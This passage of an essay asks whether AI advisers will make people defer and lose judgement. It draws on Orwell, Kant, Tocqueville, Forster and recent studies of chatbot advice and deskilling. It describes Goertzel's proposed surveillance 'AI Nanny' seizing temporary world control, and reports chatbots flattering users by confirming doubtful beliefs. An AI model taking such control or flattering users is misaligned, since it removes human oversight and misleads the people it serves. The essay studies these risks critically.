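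The New Atlantis thought Orwell's nightmare was becoming a selling point. It quotes a reviewer who wrote that sitting down with the Oculus Rift, a virtual-reality headset, felt as close as possible to being "a brain in a jar", which is almost the same image Orwell used for the logical end of mechanical progress. But in the sentence before, the reviewer enjoys getting "real exercise" in a virtual sword fight, which suggests that some people want to exert themselves even when they use machines.

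Orwell later gave a reason to expect this. Farrell quotes his review of Hitler's *Mein Kampf*, which says that people want comfort and safety but also, at least sometimes, "struggle and self-sacrifice". If he was right, people will put up some resistance to becoming soft, but this is hardly reassuring, because his example of what can appeal to the wish for struggle was Nazism.

However, the survival of hobbies is less comforting than it looks, because the record since 1937 is mostly about labour, and AI advisers replace judgement. When machines took over ploughing and weaving, a great deal of human effort moved into mental work, much of which AI can now do too. The walkers on the road to Santiago also decided for themselves to go. Someone who has grown weak from sitting can notice it and join a gym, but weakened judgement is much harder to notice in oneself.

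Judgement is also harder to keep up as a hobby. People can make a table for pleasure, and chess players can keep computers out of their games, because little depends on the result. But a father whose child has a high fever can't ignore a better adviser for the sake of practice, and Orwell's "obligation" to use the machine applies fully to him.

Orwell's principle applies much less when the machine doesn't deliver the same thing with less trouble. A bus takes Orwell to London, just as his mule would have. But if an AI system chooses for the woman with the job offer, she gets a decision without having worked out how much her career should count against her mother's last years. The principle therefore gives good reason to expect people to defer about means, but less reason to expect them to defer about aims.

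Orwell's point about taste applies best to AI. A person who gets used to smooth, agreeable advice may lose patience with the friend who tells her something awkward and true. Developers train on users' approval, so her taste also helps shape the next system, much as Orwell's shoppers encouraged more bad apples. Orwell mostly blames machines for working too well, but this part of his argument would hold even if they worked badly, because the feedback loop only requires their advice to be popular.

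### Guardians who mean well

Long before Orwell, writers worried about advisers and rulers who look after people too thoroughly. In *An Answer to the Question: "What is Enlightenment?"* (1784), Kant defines immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. He calls it self-incurred when people have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. In another translation, *What Is Enlightenment?*, such people "remain minors all their lives", which makes clearer the comparison with children who need a legal guardian.

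Kant describes a man who relies on a book for his understanding, a pastor for his conscience and a doctor for his diet, and who need not think as long as he can pay. Guardians make this worse, Kant argues, by keeping people in leading-strings, the reins that adults once used for toddlers, and then warning them how dangerous it would be to walk alone. He says people would learn to walk after a few falls.

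He therefore blames both laziness and cowardice and self-appointed guardians. The quality of the book or the doctor plays no part in his account, which puts him nearer to Frank's explanation of deference than to Altman's. His doctor example seems too harsh, given how little the patient with pneumonia gives up. But his definition is about inability, so it describes dependence and need not condemn everyone who takes advice.

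A bigger difficulty in using Kant against AI is that he assumes people would soon walk about as well as their guardians need them to. With an adviser that its users could never match, every attempt to manage alone would risk a worse result, however much they had practised. Courage would still help, but they would sometimes lose something that mattered by acting on it.

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Tocqueville expected the guardian to be the state. He thought democracies had less to fear from tyrants than from an "immense and tutelary power" that would see to people's security, pleasures and main concerns, until it had spared them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". It would soften and guide people's will, seldom forcing them to act, and they would put up with it because they had elected it themselves.

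Tocqueville says this power would be like a parent if it were preparing people for adulthood, but it tries to keep them in "perpetual childhood". This distinction is useful for judging an adviser, because two equally capable systems could differ on it. One might explain to a graduate why her email sounds rude, so that after a month she can notice the problem herself, while the other might rewrite every email without explanation for the rest of her career.

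Tocqueville was also inclined to think freedom "less necessary in great things than in little ones", although most people would rather give up control of their lunch than of their marriage. He argues that people who obey only on a few important occasions mostly keep the habit of deciding for themselves, while those who give way every day over small matters gradually lose it. They will then choose their rulers badly too.

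Tocqueville asserts that small decisions exercise the same abilities as large ones, but he doesn't show it. If he is right, giving chatbots our messages and errands could do more damage than occasionally asking them about a career. But people let maps choose their routes every day without obvious harm to the rest of their judgement.

The comparison is also limited because citizens cannot opt out of the state, while someone who dislikes ChatGPT's advice can close the window or ask a different system. Tocqueville's remedies were local elected bodies, private associations, independent courts and a free press, most of which give people such alternatives in politics. He thought a democratic government had to be active and powerful, and that the task was to stop it abusing its strength.

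The Cosmos Institute's *The Machine Stops* applies Tocqueville to AI and identifies two possible guardians. One is the recommender system, software that picks what people see next. The institute estimates that these systems now influence about a fifth of our waking lives, but it doesn't explain the figure. The other is top-down regulation of AI for safety. People who fear technology companies and people who fear regulators can therefore both appeal to Tocqueville. Regulation is closer to his own subject, but he wrote that he cared less about whom he had to obey than about being forced to obey. A company whose system people could not avoid might have worried him just as much.

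The institute took its title from E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), a story with hardly any guardian. People live in underground cells, and the Machine supplies their food, air, music and conversation. A Central Committee announces each change, but the narrator says it only gives in to pressures that nobody understands. A celebrated lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten intermediaries. UnHerd compares this culture to chatbots, which also draw on past work. Forster's people have a worse problem than second-hand learning, which is how almost everyone learns about the French Revolution. They stop checking anything, and give up even the respirators that let them visit the surface.

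Then the Machine begins to fail. The music develops a sighing noise, the bathwater stinks and the artificial fruit is mouldy. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to see to it, and after a while they get used to the defects. Each person knows one small part of the Machine, and nobody understands the whole. Eventually the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair itself. When the Machine stops, people die in the tunnels outside their cells.

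Forster's people presumably came to depend on the Machine because it worked well, but they go on depending on it as it gets worse because they have lost the means to leave and the standards they would need to complain. Altman's President, who cannot understand what ChatGPT-7 recommends, would be in a similar position if its advice slowly got worse. Forster's story is not evidence that real people would be so passive, and users of real software complain loudly and often switch. But it does show how people could start relying on an adviser because it is good and keep relying on it for other reasons.

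Stories like these can also make the choice look starker than it is. Forster's rebel, Kuno, must choose between the Machine and a surface that his society believes is deadly. In a later foreword to *Brave New World*, Huxley named the same kind of flaw as the novel's most serious defect. He had given the Savage, an outsider who visits the comfortable state, only a choice between an insane Utopia and a primitive life in a village. People deciding how to use AI advisers have many options in between, such as asking for reasons instead of answers, or keeping some decisions for themselves.

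### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Surveillance and care usually appear in separate warnings, but *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) proposes combining them. It suggests building a system that is smarter than people, though not overwhelmingly so, and giving it temporary control of the world. The system would have access to surveillance everywhere, online and offline, and would command a huge force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and preventing any technology that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance.

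Goertzel, an AI researcher, bases his case for a Nanny more on danger than on comfort. He thinks nobody can halt technological progress, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that people are losing the ability to keep watch over it. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably stays friendly. He doesn't want to hold technology back for ever, so the Nanny would give up control within 200 years. He calls the idea odious and says he would welcome a less odious but still realistic alternative.

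Goertzel's proposed AI "nanny" goes far beyond guidance, because nobody could reject it. It would combine the paternalism of Tocqueville's provident guardian with the power to dominate people through something like Orwell's telescreens. Even so, Goertzel means it to prepare people for adulthood. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up, and he expects people to spend the 200 years researching what should come next.

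O'Brien tells Winston that no one seizes power intending to give it up. Goertzel answers a similar objection by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that an AI system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to turn greedy. Even if he is right and the Nanny steps down on time, people would have gone 200 years without running their own affairs. If the Nanny had abolished involuntary death, some of those who switched it on might still be alive to advise, but they would be badly out of practice. Tocqueville doubted that people who had given up the habit of governing themselves could even choose good rulers.

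It is not obvious that Kant would have rejected Goertzel's Nanny. He admired Frederick the Great, who told his subjects to argue as much as they liked but obey, and the Nanny's instructions require it to listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals. Kant also allowed temporary restrictions while people looked for something better. But he meant a short period, and he held that no generation may stop the next from correcting mistakes. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the possibility that someone discovers a fatal flaw just after the Nanny starts work, when nobody can undo it.

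The plan for the handover is also odd for a nanny, because it doesn't require humanity to have grown up, though Goertzel hopes it will have. Under his list of goals, the system would cede control to a more intelligent AI, and if the hard problems remain unsolved after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries.

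## Whether people stop deciding for themselves as advice improves

Premise 2 of the infantilisation argument is that AI advisers will judge better than people do, and that people will therefore let the advisers make most of their decisions. This resembles Orwell's view that once a machine exists, people are under an obligation to use it. The premise would fail if people kept deciding for themselves. It would also fail if people deferred for reasons that had little to do with how good the advice was, though they might still end up helpless for those other reasons.

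### The case for deferring

Suppose a man often has to judge whether a symptom needs a doctor. He is right 70 per cent of the time, his AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 27 per cent of cases the adviser is right and he is wrong (0.9 × 0.3), and in 7 per cent he is right and the adviser is wrong (0.7 × 0.1). So when they disagree, the adviser is right about four times out of five. If asking has no drawbacks, he does best by always following the adviser, unless he can tell when it is wrong.

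If he has had the same rash before and has a 95 per cent chance of being right about it, he should trust his own judgement over this adviser's. But if the adviser were right 99 per cent of the time, he should defer to it even then. As advice improves, it makes sense to overrule it in fewer and fewer cases, and this is the best argument for the "therefore" in premise 2.

People can also be bad at judging when to reject AI advice. In an experiment described in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75 per cent of trials, and when participants overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. They would have scored better by always following it. The experiment's conditions changed how often people followed the advice, but had little effect on how well they told good advice from bad.

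This reasoning applies only to questions with right answers, so it doesn't cover choices like that of the woman with the job offer. It also treats each decision separately. Someone who follows the adviser a thousand times may get the better answer nearly every time, but the reasoning leaves out whatever he would have learned from making those decisions himself.

Most research on how people use AI advice measures something narrower than deference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By these definitions, someone who accepts everything from an adviser that never errs relies on it perfectly, even if she has stopped thinking. Measured over-reliance could therefore fall as AI improves, even while deference rises. Something similar happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where people's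 scores for appropriate reliance rose when they simply agreed with the AI more often.

### Why people hold back

Some people trust advice less because it comes from a machine. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which participants received identical computer security advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human adviser, and trusted it less when it had the AI label. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites earlier research in which some users hesitated to accept a model's predictions even though these were far more accurate than people's, and even when they came with explanations.

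This distrust may wear off. For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had instructions to personalise their answers. After the first session, people were less inclined to take advice from the personalised chatbots than from a plain one, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for an unfamiliar chatbot to know so much about them. By the fifth day, the gap had narrowed considerably.

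People also want to make some choices themselves. A couple might ask an AI system for baby names but refuse to let it pick one, even if it could predict which name they would like best, because part of what they want is to choose the name themselves. More accurate advice doesn't weaken this reason, but the reason applies only to some decisions, and hardly anyone minds if an AI system chooses their bus route.

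People find it easy to reject unwelcome advice, whoever gives it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites older experiments in which people rejected guidance that conflicted with their prior opinions. This is probably the least reliable check on deference, because a developer can remove it by making the adviser more agreeable. If a system tells the woman with the job offer to do what she was already leaning towards, she has no reason to resist, though she is hardly deferring to it either.

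### How often people follow personal advice

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, were surprised by how readily people took a chatbot's advice, given the older research. In July 2025, they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose to discuss health, careers or relationships, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

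In eight of the nine conditions, the chatbot discussed a problem in the participant's life. Its instructions varied across these eight in whether they stressed safety, asked for concrete steps or included personal information about the participant. In the ninth, the control condition, participants talked about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of the participants came back and reported what they had done.

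Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who had discussed a hobby. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent, while the other two variations made no reliable difference. Younger people and more experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely to follow the advice. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice was more consequential or harder to reverse. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

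These results call for some caution because six in ten people in the control group, who chatted about a hobby, also said they followed advice. "Following" must therefore include a good deal of easy or trivial advice, and some participants may have reported what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study also measured only whether people followed advice, which they can do without deferring to the chatbot. A man who rang his sister after the conversation may have weighed the chatbot's reasons and agreed with them, or he may have been planning to ring her anyway.

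The advice did not make people measurably happier than a chat about hobbies did. Participants who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice reported greater improvements in well-being, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies.

This is some evidence against premise 2, the claim that people defer because the advice is good. Three-quarters of these participants followed advice that, on average, seems to have done little for them. However, advice can be good without making someone happier within three weeks. The version of GPT-4o they used also dates from May 2024, so the study is weak evidence of how much the best current systems can help.

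People may also become more willing to take advice simply because they get used to the adviser. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days went by, and said they were more willing to take its advice. This also happened with the plain chatbot, which kept no record of earlier sessions and so could not have been learning about them from one session to the next. The increases were small, and everyone in the study used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from getting used to taking part.

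After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts. Their comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The researchers suggest that this chatbot seemed more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend. If the fall lasted outside a study, it would matter for self-direction, because friends and experts are among the people best placed to tell someone that her chatbot is wrong.

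### Handing over decisions in everyday use

An experiment can't show how often people hand over decisions when no researcher has asked them to seek advice. Sharma and colleagues, who include researchers at the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, held between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models do most of the reading. One model screened out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

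They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really her own, or act in ways that don't fit her values. They also looked for signs that this had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Conversations with signs that it came about |
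| --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a doubtful belief, for instance that colleagues are conspiring against the user | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user lets Claude settle a moral question, for instance whether her partner is a bad person | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over a decision or action that depends on her values, for instance what to write when ending a relationship | 0.018% |

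Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

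Only some of this is users deferring to Claude. In the typical case of reality distortion, a user brings Claude a suspicion, Claude agrees emphatically, and the user builds on that agreement. Claude is deferring to the user, which is nearly the opposite of what premise 2 predicts.

The other two kinds fit the premise much better. Some users repeatedly asked whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's verdicts without offering their own reasoning. Others asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, apparently sent the message word for word, and came back for the next one. In one group of conversations the classifier rated as severely dependent, users asked for instructions on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first.

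The 0.018 per cent figure for action distortion covers cases with signs that the distortion had actually happened. Many of these users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". This suggests that people care about making some choices themselves, though they may realise it only afterwards. Sharma and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message a week later has little reason to go back and tell Claude.

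The method has other limits. The data don't link conversations by the same user, so a rate of one in 1,000 could mean that many people do this occasionally or that a few do it every day. The AI classifier came within one step of human ratings in over 95 per cent of test cases, but one step is a large error on a four-step scale. A single transcript may not show whether a user has no idea what to say or knows what she means and wants help with the wording. Claude users may also differ from users of other chatbots.

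The researchers also looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, as expected if premise 2 is true. But it took several months, whereas a new model is released on a single day. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people rate conversations to complain about them, so worrying conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues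 do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

Their data cannot track individuals over time, so people's accounts of their own habits are useful. Milton and colleagues collected such accounts from their young American respondents through an online questionnaire with open-ended questions. The 74 who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others typically used them several times a week. The two groups did not differ in how long they spent in one sitting.

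Dependent respondents described asking chatbots where to eat and what to do about work, health and other life decisions. One felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Another respondent knew a parent who had asked a chatbot to set the children's daily routine, including when they got up and went to bed. These accounts resemble Altman's description of young people who tell ChatGPT everything, but they don't show how many such people there are.

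Some of their reasons had little to do with wanting wiser advice. A programmer felt pressure to work faster and thought hours of unaided effort now brought little benefit, which is similar to Orwell's point about the bus to London. The questionnaire covered 15 features of chatbot design, and only one clearly separated the two groups. Dependent respondents were more likely to say they used chatbots more because the chatbots validated their thoughts and feelings. They also thought more highly of AI than the others, which fits premise 2, but people who use something several times a day may come to think well of it.

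### Following wrong advice

If people deferred because advice was good, they would presumably defer much less when it was bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

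In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, without telling the participants. Participants consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, whether its answer was right or wrong. When they did, they followed right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong answers 79.8 per cent.

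The second figure probably exaggerates how much they deferred. People without the chatbot got only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, so some of those who "followed" the wrong answer would surely have given it anyway. The change in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent on puzzles where the chatbot was right and fell to 31.5 per cent where it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 per cent on average compared with 65 per cent for those without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

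People used advice better when they had a reason to care about the answer and could see their mistakes. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Personal decisions usually matter more than 20 cents, but feedback on them is seldom as quick. For example, someone who sends a break-up message written by a chatbot may never learn whether her own would have been kinder.

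An adviser can also stop people from noticing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which participants could decline to answer. When they had AI advice, they almost stopped declining, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing depended on accuracy, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Rewards for accuracy reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

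The researchers suggest that a fluent answer makes people feel sooner that they know enough. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw similarly describes AI as available at any time, on almost any subject, and confident in tone. A chatbot could have all these features and still give mediocre advice.

The way advice is presented also matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test with 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the AI model got wrong. Showing people the model's two leading answers helped them when the model was right but not when it was wrong, and they adopted wrong answers more often than not. Having people work on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not produce the same imbalance. Developers may therefore be able to reduce deference without making the model less capable.

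### Why companies may encourage deference

Developers often train models on users' approval, so it matters whether users approve of answers that take decisions away from them. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment.

Developers can use ratings like these to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer. They then train later chatbots to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Those chatbots may learn to give firm verdicts and ready-made messages more often, even if nobody at the company wants users to become dependent.

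However, approval was well below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values. People seem to dislike this outcome when they notice it, but they usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. A man may give a thumbs up to a message for his ex-wife because it sounds dignified, and learn only the next day that she found it cold.

Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the preference models. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers the model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The developers had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so one trained on raw approval might do worse. The result suggests that training pushes assistants towards disempowering answers less than the thumbs-up ratings alone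 would imply, but also that ordinary training doesn't protect users from such answers.

Commercial pressure could also encourage people to stop deciding for themselves. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports on Moot, an app in which five AI personas debate and vote on a user's life choices. Its selling point is that it decides for the user. General-purpose chatbots face milder pressure to do the same. If a chatbot asks someone with a job offer what she thinks before answering, she may find this tiring and switch to a rival that simply tells her what to do.

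Flattery may also make people more likely to follow a chatbot's advice. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, although a broader measure of sycophancy made no difference. Companies also have reasons not to encourage unhealthy reliance, and they can adopt rules against it. A subscriber may cancel if her chatbot keeps giving her bad advice, but only if she notices that the advice is bad.

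### Whether deference rises with capability

Many people already follow AI advice on particular questions, but few seem to hand over most of their decisions, though the best data count conversations rather than people. Premise 2 is therefore far from true today, even for many regular chatbot users.

The deference that worries researchers appears most often in conversations about personal relationships, where there is little evidence that AI judges better than the people involved. If people deferred mainly because AI was capable, we would expect the opposite. But part of the pattern comes from how Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment. They count only decisions that depend on someone's values, so a programmer who accepts all of Claude's code without reading it doesn't appear in their figures. He may be deferring more than anyone, but mostly about how to achieve his goals.

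*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) suggests that AI's capability affects deference more indirectly. In this experiment, whether people asked for AI advice depended on how good they thought AI was at the task. Once they had the advice, those beliefs were unrelated to how much they relied on it, but people who used AI more often in daily life relied on the advice more. This is a correlation, and people inclined to rely on AI may use it more for that reason. But if habit makes people rely on advice, better AI could increase deference by giving them more reasons to ask, even if they hardly judge the quality of each answer.

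Altman's explanation, that people defer because the adviser is better, works best for questions where they soon find out who was right. Shaw and Nave's participants who received feedback did become more selective. For personal decisions, Frank's explanation fits the evidence better, since people seem to defer largely because the adviser is always available and sounds confident.

None of these experiments assigned people advisers of different quality for their own decisions and then tracked those people for months. Such a trial would directly test the "therefore" in premise 2. If people with the better adviser handed over many more decisions, including ones they had wanted to keep, Altman's explanation would look much stronger. If both groups handed over about the same number, the adviser's capability would matter less than how easy and pleasant it was to consult.

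## Whether people lose abilities when AI does the thinking

Some people already let AI systems settle questions that they could have worked out themselves. If premise 3 is right, they will lose, or never gain, the ability to direct their own lives. Since 2025, researchers have run experiments on how well people work alone after an AI system has helped them, and several found that people did worse. But these experiments involved fractions, essays, computer code and bowel examinations, so they test premise 3 only indirectly.

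### How help can get in the way of learning

People mostly learn a skill by trying it, getting things wrong and finding out why. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?* (2025), Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues draw on research into "desirable difficulties", which are ways of studying that slow people down but help them remember. For example, a student who tries to recall a formula before looking it up may do worse today than one who keeps the page open, but she will probably remember it better next month.

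Help can leave the useful part of the effort in place. A physics student who uses a calculator skips the long division but still has to work out the physics. If a chatbot writes out the whole solution, she can hand it in without having thought about forces. Good teachers avoid this by scaffolding, which means giving a lot of support at first and withdrawing it as the student improves.

People are also poor judges of how much they have learned. Favero and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to work actively in class learned more than students who listened to smooth lectures, but felt they had learned less. They mistook the effort for a sign of failure. A chatbot's fluent explanation could mislead people in the same way, because following someone else's reasoning feels a lot like being able to produce it.

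Losing an ability is different from never acquiring it. Unused abilities fade over weeks to years, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, note that people relearn things much faster than they first learned them. Someone who spoke good French at twenty can probably regain much of it at fifty, while someone who never learned any has to start from nothing. Relearning helps less in an emergency, because a pilot whose autopilot fails must fly the plane immediately.

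Worries like this are older than AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later feared similar harm from printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues accept that human ability survived all of these. They think AI is different, most fundamentally because a personalised system learns more about its user with each exchange, while the user gets less practice at whatever the system does for her. They add that companies often design AI products to keep people using them, and that AI can take over judgement itself, whereas earlier tools each took over one limited function, such as memory or arithmetic. These are good reasons to take the worry seriously, but they don't show that judgement fades from disuse the way mental arithmetic does.

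### Learning something new

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill when AI helps them with the work. The experiment came out of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming. Fifty-two programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write correct code for both tasks, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

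The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't reliably faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant. However, everyone with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

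The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI had more practice at it. During the tasks, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

The two researchers also watched recordings of participants' screens and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

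| How participants used the assistant | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it check or fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
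| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

People who used the assistant to understand Trio scored about as well as people without it, or better. But the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious to begin with. Everyone also earned the same fee however much they learned, and was told to work as fast as possible. Someone who needed Trio for her job might have read the code more carefully.

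The AI group rated their own learning lower than the other group rated theirs, and some wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. So AI help doesn't always give people an illusion of competence, though these participants seem to have noticed the problem too late to do much about it.

Trials with students have found similar harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which practising mathematics with GPT-4 made high-school students worse at it when they later worked alone. A version that acted more like a tutor partly prevented the harm. In another trial the paper cites, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework also performed worse afterwards, and the effect lasted.

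There are signs of the same thing outside experiments. *PAUSE* (2026) analyses 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI can easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so other changes in the same years may have contributed.

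*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs in their records that AI was replacing practice. Users with stronger signs of this tended to improve more slowly, but the pattern did not hold for those who had qualified for elite contests. One explanation is that contests that prohibit AI select for people who use it to support their practice. If so, AI could widen the gap in skill between people who want to learn and those who just want to finish the task.

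### Giving up sooner

Because a skill is of little use to someone who won't try, Liu and colleagues measured persistence as well as performance in three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, that already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

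People who had lost the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

Part of this gap probably came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions.

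The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent. The AI group also skipped slightly more, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions and found larger effects. After losing the chatbot, people answered 76 per cent correctly and skipped 8 per cent, while those who had never had it answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent.

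The loss of ability seems to depend on what people ask the AI for. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers, and these people solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Both groups of chatbot users had access to the same system, so its capability can't explain the difference, though their motivation might.

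Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave up. After getting answers in seconds, people may find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, as Orwell expected to find a two-day walk unbearable while buses passed him. They also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone. But some of the results have simpler explanations. People who let a chatbot do their fractions got less practice than people who did their own, and some may have been annoyed to lose a convenient tool for no stated reason.

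The experiments also can't show how long the effect lasts. Participants had the chatbot for only part of a session of about 15 minutes, and the researchers tested them immediately after removing it. The reluctance to try might wear off within hours or build up over years of daily use.

### Whether experienced doctors lose their skills

Most of the people in these experiments were learning something or doing exercises that didn't matter to them. Doctors with decades of practice are a better test of whether people lose an ability they already have.

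*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but used it only on some days. In the three months before the AI arrived, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI.

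These doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, so if AI caused the fall, their experience did little to prevent it. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres also became much busier, with examinations rising from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from the waiting list. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found.

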